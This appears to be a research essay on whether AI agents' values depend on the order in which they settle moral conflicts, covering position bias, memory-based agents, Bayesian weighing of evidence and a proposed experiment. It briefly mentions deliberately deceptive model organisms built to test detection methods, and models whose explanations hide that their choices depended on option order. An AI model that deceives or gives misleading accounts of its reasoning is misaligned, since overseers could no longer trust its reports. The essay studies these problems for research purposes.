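| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

DeepSeek V3.2 became less biased in its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and Li and colleagues describe models of this kind as nearly immune to position bias. But the step-by-step prompt didn't help GPT-5.2, and its gap widened to 8.1 points when the prompt also contained worked examples. The measure could also miss some order effects, because overall accuracy wouldn't change if moving the correct answer made a model get some questions wrong and an equal number of others right.

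A model can reason its way past position bias on an exam question by working out the answer before looking for it among the options. A close conflict between honesty and kindness may have no answer to work out first, and reasoning may even increase the bias when models choose according to preference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated the position bias of four small models with and without reasoning before the choice. With reasoning, the bias grew in three of them, for example from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B. In the fourth, Qwen 3 8B, it switched from one position to the other (0.31 to −1.14). The paper suggests that the models may have been rationalising the bias. The result may not apply to today's leading models, which reason much better.

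Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, varied the amount of reasoning more systematically, though order wasn't among the six biases in the study. Seven models answered 30 management questions with and without an irrelevant influence, such as a misleading number or a change of wording. In all four model families, the reasoning models were slightly more biased than their counterparts without reasoning, but the average difference of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 could be due to chance. No model's bias fell reliably as it used more reasoning. But the models often used little of the reasoning available to them (Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 of a possible 8,192 tokens), so the experiment doesn't show what very long deliberation would do.

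One simple instruction may have worked better. Anchoring occurs when an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the question before answering, anchoring fell on all five questions that tested it. With so few questions, the result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). If the result holds, a procedure that targets a particular influence could do more than general reflection, but someone would first have to identify that influence.

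Most evidence on whether models can correct their own moral mistakes comes from work on offensive language and social bias. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that instructing a model to correct itself improves its answers but hardly changes how it represents the immoral content internally. An agent that corrected one order-dependent verdict might similarly keep the disposition that produced it. No one seems to have run an experiment that tells a model its own verdict depended on order and then asks it to correct the mistake.

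### What reflection could leave in place

An agent that kept its original cases could probably find and remove many order effects by replaying the cases in different orders. If it prefers the option listed first or gives extra weight to the latest argument, its answers will differ between replays. The agent can also detect the effect of an early verdict that it hasn't yet built upon, but it has to leave the verdict out of the context when it replays the case, because models tend to stick to their own earlier answers when they can see them.

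An order effect would be much harder to detect if the agent later found other reasons for the principle it had adopted. Suppose an agent places need above rules because it considered the pharmacist's case before the teacher's. Over the following months, it notices that rules often fail to anticipate hardship, that people thank it for compassionate advice, and that the principle resolves many new cases neatly. When it replays the two original cases, it consults these reasons and reaches the same result in both orders, even though the original order determined which reasons it went looking for.

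Reviewing the reasons for a choice may not help, because the reasons could be good. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared an original proposal for machine-learning research with a version that contained a methodological flaw. They often chose the original in one order but not in the other. When they did choose it, their explanations usually identified the real flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 identified it in 92% of the cases where it chose the original in only one order. A reader of those explanations would think the model had chosen on the merits, but reversing the proposals would have changed its choice.

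An early commitment could also distort how an agent weighs later evidence against it. *DERELAB* (2026) asked models whether a conclusion still held after new information arrived, and then whether that information had strengthened or weakened the case for it. Six models also answered the questions in reverse order. One of them was worse at recognising that the new information weakened the case when it had first said that the conclusion still held. A result from one model doesn't establish a general tendency, but an agent that had relied on a principle for months would have far more commitments to defend.

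The order in which cases were introduced may have influenced a whole academic field. Many philosophers think it permissible to divert the trolley even if the side track loops back to the five people, so that they survive only because the trolley hits the one person on the loop. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Mike Otsuka suggests that they may think so because the looping case first appeared in a discussion of the ordinary trolley case, where most people find diverting the trolley acceptable. He once gave students a looping case after a case like Push, before they had heard of the ordinary one, and most of those who offered an opinion thought it wrong to kill the one person. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers and found no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the author's conclusions, so the suggestion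 remains a conjecture.

An agent with a complete log could give its early cases to a fresh copy in a different order and let the copy develop its own principles, whereas philosophers can't rerun the history of their field. If the copy reached a different principle, it would also have its own reasons for it. The agent would then have to judge between the two sets of reasons using values that its own history had already shaped.

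## How strong is the evidence, and which observations would change that?

A likelihood ratio measures how much an observation should change someone's confidence in a hypothesis. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that a future agent's final values will depend on the order in which it settles its conflicts, and the observation is that today's models show order effects within a conversation. Bayes' rule gives

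new odds = old odds × P(observation if path-dependent) / P(observation if not).

The probabilities here are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. Suppose that order effects in conversation are 95% likely if an AI's long-run settling is path-dependent and 85% likely if it isn't. Observing them gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.12, which should move someone who was 50% confident in path dependence to about 53%. An observation that is 60% likely if settling is path-dependent and 10% likely if it isn't has a ratio of 6, and would move the same person from 50% to about 86%.

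| Starting probability | After a ratio of 1.12 | After a ratio of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 40% |
| 50% | 53% | 86% |
| 90% | 91% | 98% |

A sceptic and a believer who both accept the conversation experiments therefore end up almost where they began.

The 85% is high because changing the order of a conversation changes the text the model reads. A model would treat both orders identically only if training had taught it to ignore the difference, and training often teaches it to take order into account, since people who raise an objection last may want it to affect the answer. A model is therefore likely to show order effects whether its successors settle their values one at a time, all together or not at all.

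More studies of the same kind would add little evidence, because their results share a cause. Once a few studies have shown that models respond to order, another is almost certain to find the same thing under either hypothesis, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. By comparison, ten independent observations with a ratio of 1.12 each would have a combined ratio of about 3, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 75%.

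Philosophers of physics have studied a similar problem. Nobody can check directly whether black holes emit the faint radiation that Stephen Hawking predicted, so physicists look for its counterpart in laboratory systems that obey similar equations. In *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016) argue that these experiments can support Hawking's prediction if there is a "universality argument", a reason to think that the effect doesn't depend on the details in which the two systems differ. In their model, the support levels off as experimenters add more kinds of laboratory system.

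*What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* defends the opposite view. To apply the laboratory result to a black hole, physicists have to assume that their equations describe the black hole adequately, which is part of what they wanted to establish. The same objection applies to anyone who reasons from chatbots to future agents by assuming that the agents will hold their values the way chatbots handle a conversation.

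### Agents that keep their values as text

That assumption is true by construction for an agent whose only persistent state is reloaded text, because its notes affect the model through the same mechanism as a conversation. This is the kind of universality argument that Dardashti and colleagues require, and it covers a realistic type of agent. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *PATH-Bench* that many agents built for long-term learning keep the model frozen and store their experience as memories or skills, because constantly updating the weights is expensive and can destroy old abilities.

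For this kind of agent, the informative observation is that a note about one conflict changes the verdict on another. Without this effect, an early verdict could hardly influence later ones. Suppose the effect is 90% likely if the agent's settling is path-dependent and 45% likely if it isn't, since many agents would respond to their notes, but too weakly for an early verdict to last. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so observing the effect raises a 50% prior to 67%.

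Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, found that stored text can influence decisions to which it is irrelevant. They gave agents memories of preferences such as impatience, cost-consciousness or risk tolerance, then set tasks to which those preferences didn't apply. In eight models, the memories worsened the agents' tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. Neither prompt warnings nor relevance filters fully solved the problem. The researchers had repeatedly refined the scenarios as a stress test, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The memories also recorded preferences, whereas path dependence requires an agent's own verdicts to influence its later ones.

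An agent that rewrites its own weights is a different case, because a strong response to reading a verdict needn't imply a strong response to training on it. Unless someone finds a universality argument that connects the two processes, the ratio for such an agent stays close to 1.12.

### A model without order effects could still be path-dependent

Suppose developers built a model whose answers never changed when they reversed the order of the material. Under the illustrative figures, this result would be 5% likely if settling is path-dependent and 15% likely if it isn't, so a 50% prior on path dependence would fall to 25%. That large a drop depends on the gap between two rough guesses. If the result were 8% likely without path dependence instead of 15%, the probability would fall only to 38%.

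The inference is also weak because memory can create path dependence even when the model itself is insensitive to order. Suppose an agent stores ten notes and drops the oldest whenever it adds a new one. Two copies that settle the same 30 conflicts in different orders can end up with different notes. They might then answer differently even if shuffling the same ten notes would not change the model's answers. A rule that protects early notes from contradiction, like the one Lam and colleagues propose, could have the same effect.

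Training can also produce order effects. For example, a learner might have a single weight that starts at 0 and two lessons, with targets of 1 and −1, that each move the weight halfway towards their target. If the lesson with target 1 comes first, the weight moves to 0.5 and then to −0.25. In the other order, it moves to −0.5 and then to 0.25. Developers can reduce this effect by shuffling the training data and repeating it many times, but an agent that trains on its own experience receives it in the order it happened.

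Evidence on how training order affects agents is limited. *Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports results for one small model trained on mathematics, science and code in three different orders. The paper's own method had the highest average score in all three, but the resulting models could still have learned different things, and the tests measured skills, not values.

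### When today's models are a fair guide

Even a clear result about today's agents would still have to hold for agents that don't exist yet. The best-studied attempts to predict large AI systems from small ones are scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's size and training data to its loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text). In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted such a law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million.

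Lourie and colleagues could not see the law when they tried only four training configurations at each size, but it became accurate when they tried 256. Small models were much more sensitive to the choice of configuration. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. An erratic result in a small model can therefore come from poor tuning and disappear in a larger one. Lourie and colleagues recommend using small experiments mainly to understand how a model behaves as it grows, because extrapolating exact numbers compounds small errors.

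Model behaviour scales less predictably than loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases, and that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. Order effects are more like task performance than loss, so it is safer to predict that future models will show carryover than to predict how large it will be.

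Epoch AI's essay *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that extrapolating from current systems works better for tasks they can already do at some minimal level than for tasks they can barely do. Carryover belongs to the first group, because researchers can already measure it in successive models. Deliberately turning conflicting values into lasting priorities probably belongs to the second, so forecasting it has to rely more on arguments about why an agent would do it.

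Artificial experiments can also be too simple to be informative. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* describes a project that built deceptive models to test methods of detecting deception. The organiser judged the models too simple for the results to transfer to powerful AI, or even to the best current models, but thought the methods might still help others build better tests. An agent that settles a dozen invented dilemmas might be too simple in the same way.

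### An experiment with the same conflicts in different orders

Yang and colleagues have run the closest experiment, though it measured performance at coding and using tools rather than goals. In a preliminary study, they gave four agents the same 50 tasks in two orders, with three runs of each. The agent that ranked first in one order ranked last in the other. Ranks can change when scores differ only slightly, so the change in rank doesn't show how large the effect was.

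A more controlled test measured eight agents on the same coding task three times, with five other tasks before the second attempt and five more before the third. Each group of five contained only tasks expected to help or only tasks expected to interfere. The most recent group had the most influence. Seven of the eight agents recovered when helpful tasks followed interfering ones, and five lost part of their gain when interfering tasks followed helpful ones. If values behaved like coding skill, the effects of early accidents would tend to fade. But a coding task lets an agent discover that an old habit doesn't work, whereas a close conflict between honesty and kindness may not.

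To test how order affects a model's values, researchers could first ask it to resolve each value conflict in a fresh context. List's theorem implies that if an agent settles conflicts strictly one at a time, with earlier decisions constraining later ones, two orders can lead to opposite conclusions only if the verdicts it gives separately are inconsistent. Researchers could then compare a set of conflicts where those verdicts form cycles with a set where they fit a single ranking. If order affected both sets equally, something other than sequential settling, such as errors in the model's notes, would have to explain the effect on the consistent set.

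Each agent would then meet the same conflicts over many sessions, with unrelated work in between. Every session would start in a fresh context, so only the agent's persistent state could carry over. The simulated users would neither praise nor criticise its verdicts, because steady rewards could push every order towards the same result. Running each of twenty orders ten times would give 200 runs. Each order needs repeated runs because Das and colleagues observed that identical task sequences can lead an agent to make different edits.

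Researchers would run four versions of the agent, switching two features on and off:

- **Memory:** whether the agent can save notes and read them in later sessions.
- **Self-editing:** whether the agent can change its standing instructions.

With both features off, sessions share nothing, so any differences between final values should come from chance. These differences set the noise floor. A consistent effect of order here would suggest a fault in the experiment, such as memory that the researchers didn't know about.

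After the last session, the researchers would freeze the agent's notes and instructions and then test it. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) did something similar on a small scale, building an agent's memory from programming tasks in five shuffled orders and freezing it before the test. The test questions, like Yang and colleagues' repeated task, should never enter the agent's memory, because the test itself would then change the agent.

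The test would ask the agent to choose between violations of different moral principles, presenting each pair in both orders. In *Do large language models rank moral values*, reversing the order within pairs almost completely reversed one of the rankings. The test should also include tasks that require the agent to act, since Geng and colleagues found that models' actions and stated beliefs can shift by different amounts.

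Finally, the agent would read all the conflicts and its own notes together, revise whatever it wanted and take the test again. Because even a list of conflicts has an order, several copies of the agent should review the same material in different random orders. Some copies should also receive a warning that order may have influenced them, since an agent might not check for this on its own. Stroganov examined 631 notes and explanations that models wrote while improving their own instructions, and none considered that a difference between two versions might be due to chance.

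### Separating order from chance

The outcome is the distance between two agents' final values. A simple measure of distance is the share of pairs of moral principles that the two agents rank in opposite ways. Seven principles make 21 pairs, so a distance of 0.10 means that the agents disagree on about two. Let W be the average distance between repeat runs with the same order, and B the average distance between runs with different orders. The effect of order is B − W.

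The table shows three possible results for an agent with memory, if the distance without memory or self-editing is 0.10.

| W, same order | B, different orders | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | History has no lasting effect |
| 0.12 | 0.30 | Order changes the final values |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | Chance events last, but order makes no difference |

An agent that made its first verdict at random and then copied its own record would behave like the Pólya urn, and two runs of the same order would differ as much as two runs of different orders. Its final values would still be path-dependent, and testing one copy would tell developers little about another. But the differences would come from random sampling, so order effects in conversations would be the wrong evidence for this kind of path dependence.

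Even if order had no effect, B − W would rarely be exactly zero. Researchers can find out how large a difference chance could produce by shuffling the labels that record each run's order, as Stroganov did with model labels, and recalculating B − W thousands of times.

Comparing final values with one another also avoids mistaking a general drift for path dependence. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) simulated people with survey-based value profiles and had them hold repeated conversations. Individual profiles changed little, but in every model the changes favoured survival-oriented values. If every order produced the same drift, B − W would still be zero.

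Running the four versions 200 times each, with 100 sessions per run, would take 80,000 sessions. Temkit's experiment used about that many calls, but each session would probably take several. The researchers would also have to repeat the experiment on other models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on the use of language models in psychology, warns that findings about one model don't automatically apply to another and recommends testing different wordings, tasks, model families and versions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also recommends treating a single study as evidence about one configuration.

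### Observations that would change the odds

The probabilities in the next table are again illustrative. They show roughly how far each observation might move someone who starts at 50%.

| Observation | Probability if path-dependent | Probability if not | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values still differ by order after researchers delete the transcripts | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| The feedback slope for new conflicts is above 1 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
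| Agents defend principles that order caused, even after learning the cause | 50% | 20% | 71% |
| Final values cluster by model and not by history | 30% | 80% | 27% |
| One joint review removes the differences | 25% | 75% | 25% |

These observations are not independent, so multiplying all the ratios would exaggerate their combined weight. For instance, a steep feedback slope would make lasting differences more likely.

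If deleting the transcripts removed the differences between orders, the agents would have behaved like chatbots with very long conversations. If the differences remained, the agents would have moved their verdicts into notes or instructions. If B − W fell from 0.20 to 0.14 after the deletion, 70% of the effect would have survived. Tallam predicts a ratchet, in which later reversals remove less because the agent has already built other records on the change. Researchers could test this by deleting transcripts after 20 sessions in some runs and after 100 in others.

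Researchers have to measure the feedback slope on new conflicts, because models almost always repeat a visible answer to the same question. They could fill an agent's store with verdicts that are 40% or 60% "yes" and measure its next verdict on a different case. With a slope of 1.2, the chance of "yes" would rise from 38% to 62%. About 1,250 trials at each level would give a standard error of roughly 0.1 on the slope. More extreme histories are less suitable because they can miss a steeper slope near 50%. The agent that follows the majority of three random notes, for instance, has an average slope of only 1.18 between stores with 10% and 90% "yes" verdicts, well below its slope near 50%.

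Suppose one order leads an agent to put need above rules, and another leads its copy to do the opposite. Researchers could tell both agents what caused the difference and ask them to reconsider. If one principle were better supported, both agents should move towards it. If each kept its own principle and gave good reasons, the effect of order would have persisted despite the most direct correction available.

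An agent that gave up its principle might only be deferring to the researchers. To check this, the researchers could take a principle that agents reach in every order and falsely tell other agents that order had caused it. If those agents gave it up just as readily, they would be agreeing with whatever they heard. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier efforts to show that apes could learn language, calls for this kind of control. It also calls for less reliance on anecdotes, which would include a single transcript of an agent eloquently defending a principle it held only because of order.

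**Clustering by model.** Researchers could give several models the same set of orders, then compare pairs of agents that have the same model and different histories with pairs that have different models and the same history. If the average distance between final values were 0.10 for the first kind of pair and 0.35 for the second, training would explain most of the final values. Stroganov's runs showed a modest tendency in this direction, but no two runs had the same history. Agents with the same model might also agree on most conflicts but split by history on the few where the model was evenly divided. The average could hide this, so those conflicts need a separate comparison.

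If a single joint review brought agents with different histories to the same values, accidents early in those histories would matter only until someone asked for a review. Researchers should let the agents continue for perhaps another 50 sessions and test them again. If the differences returned, the review would have corrected the agents' verdicts but left in place the notes that produced them.
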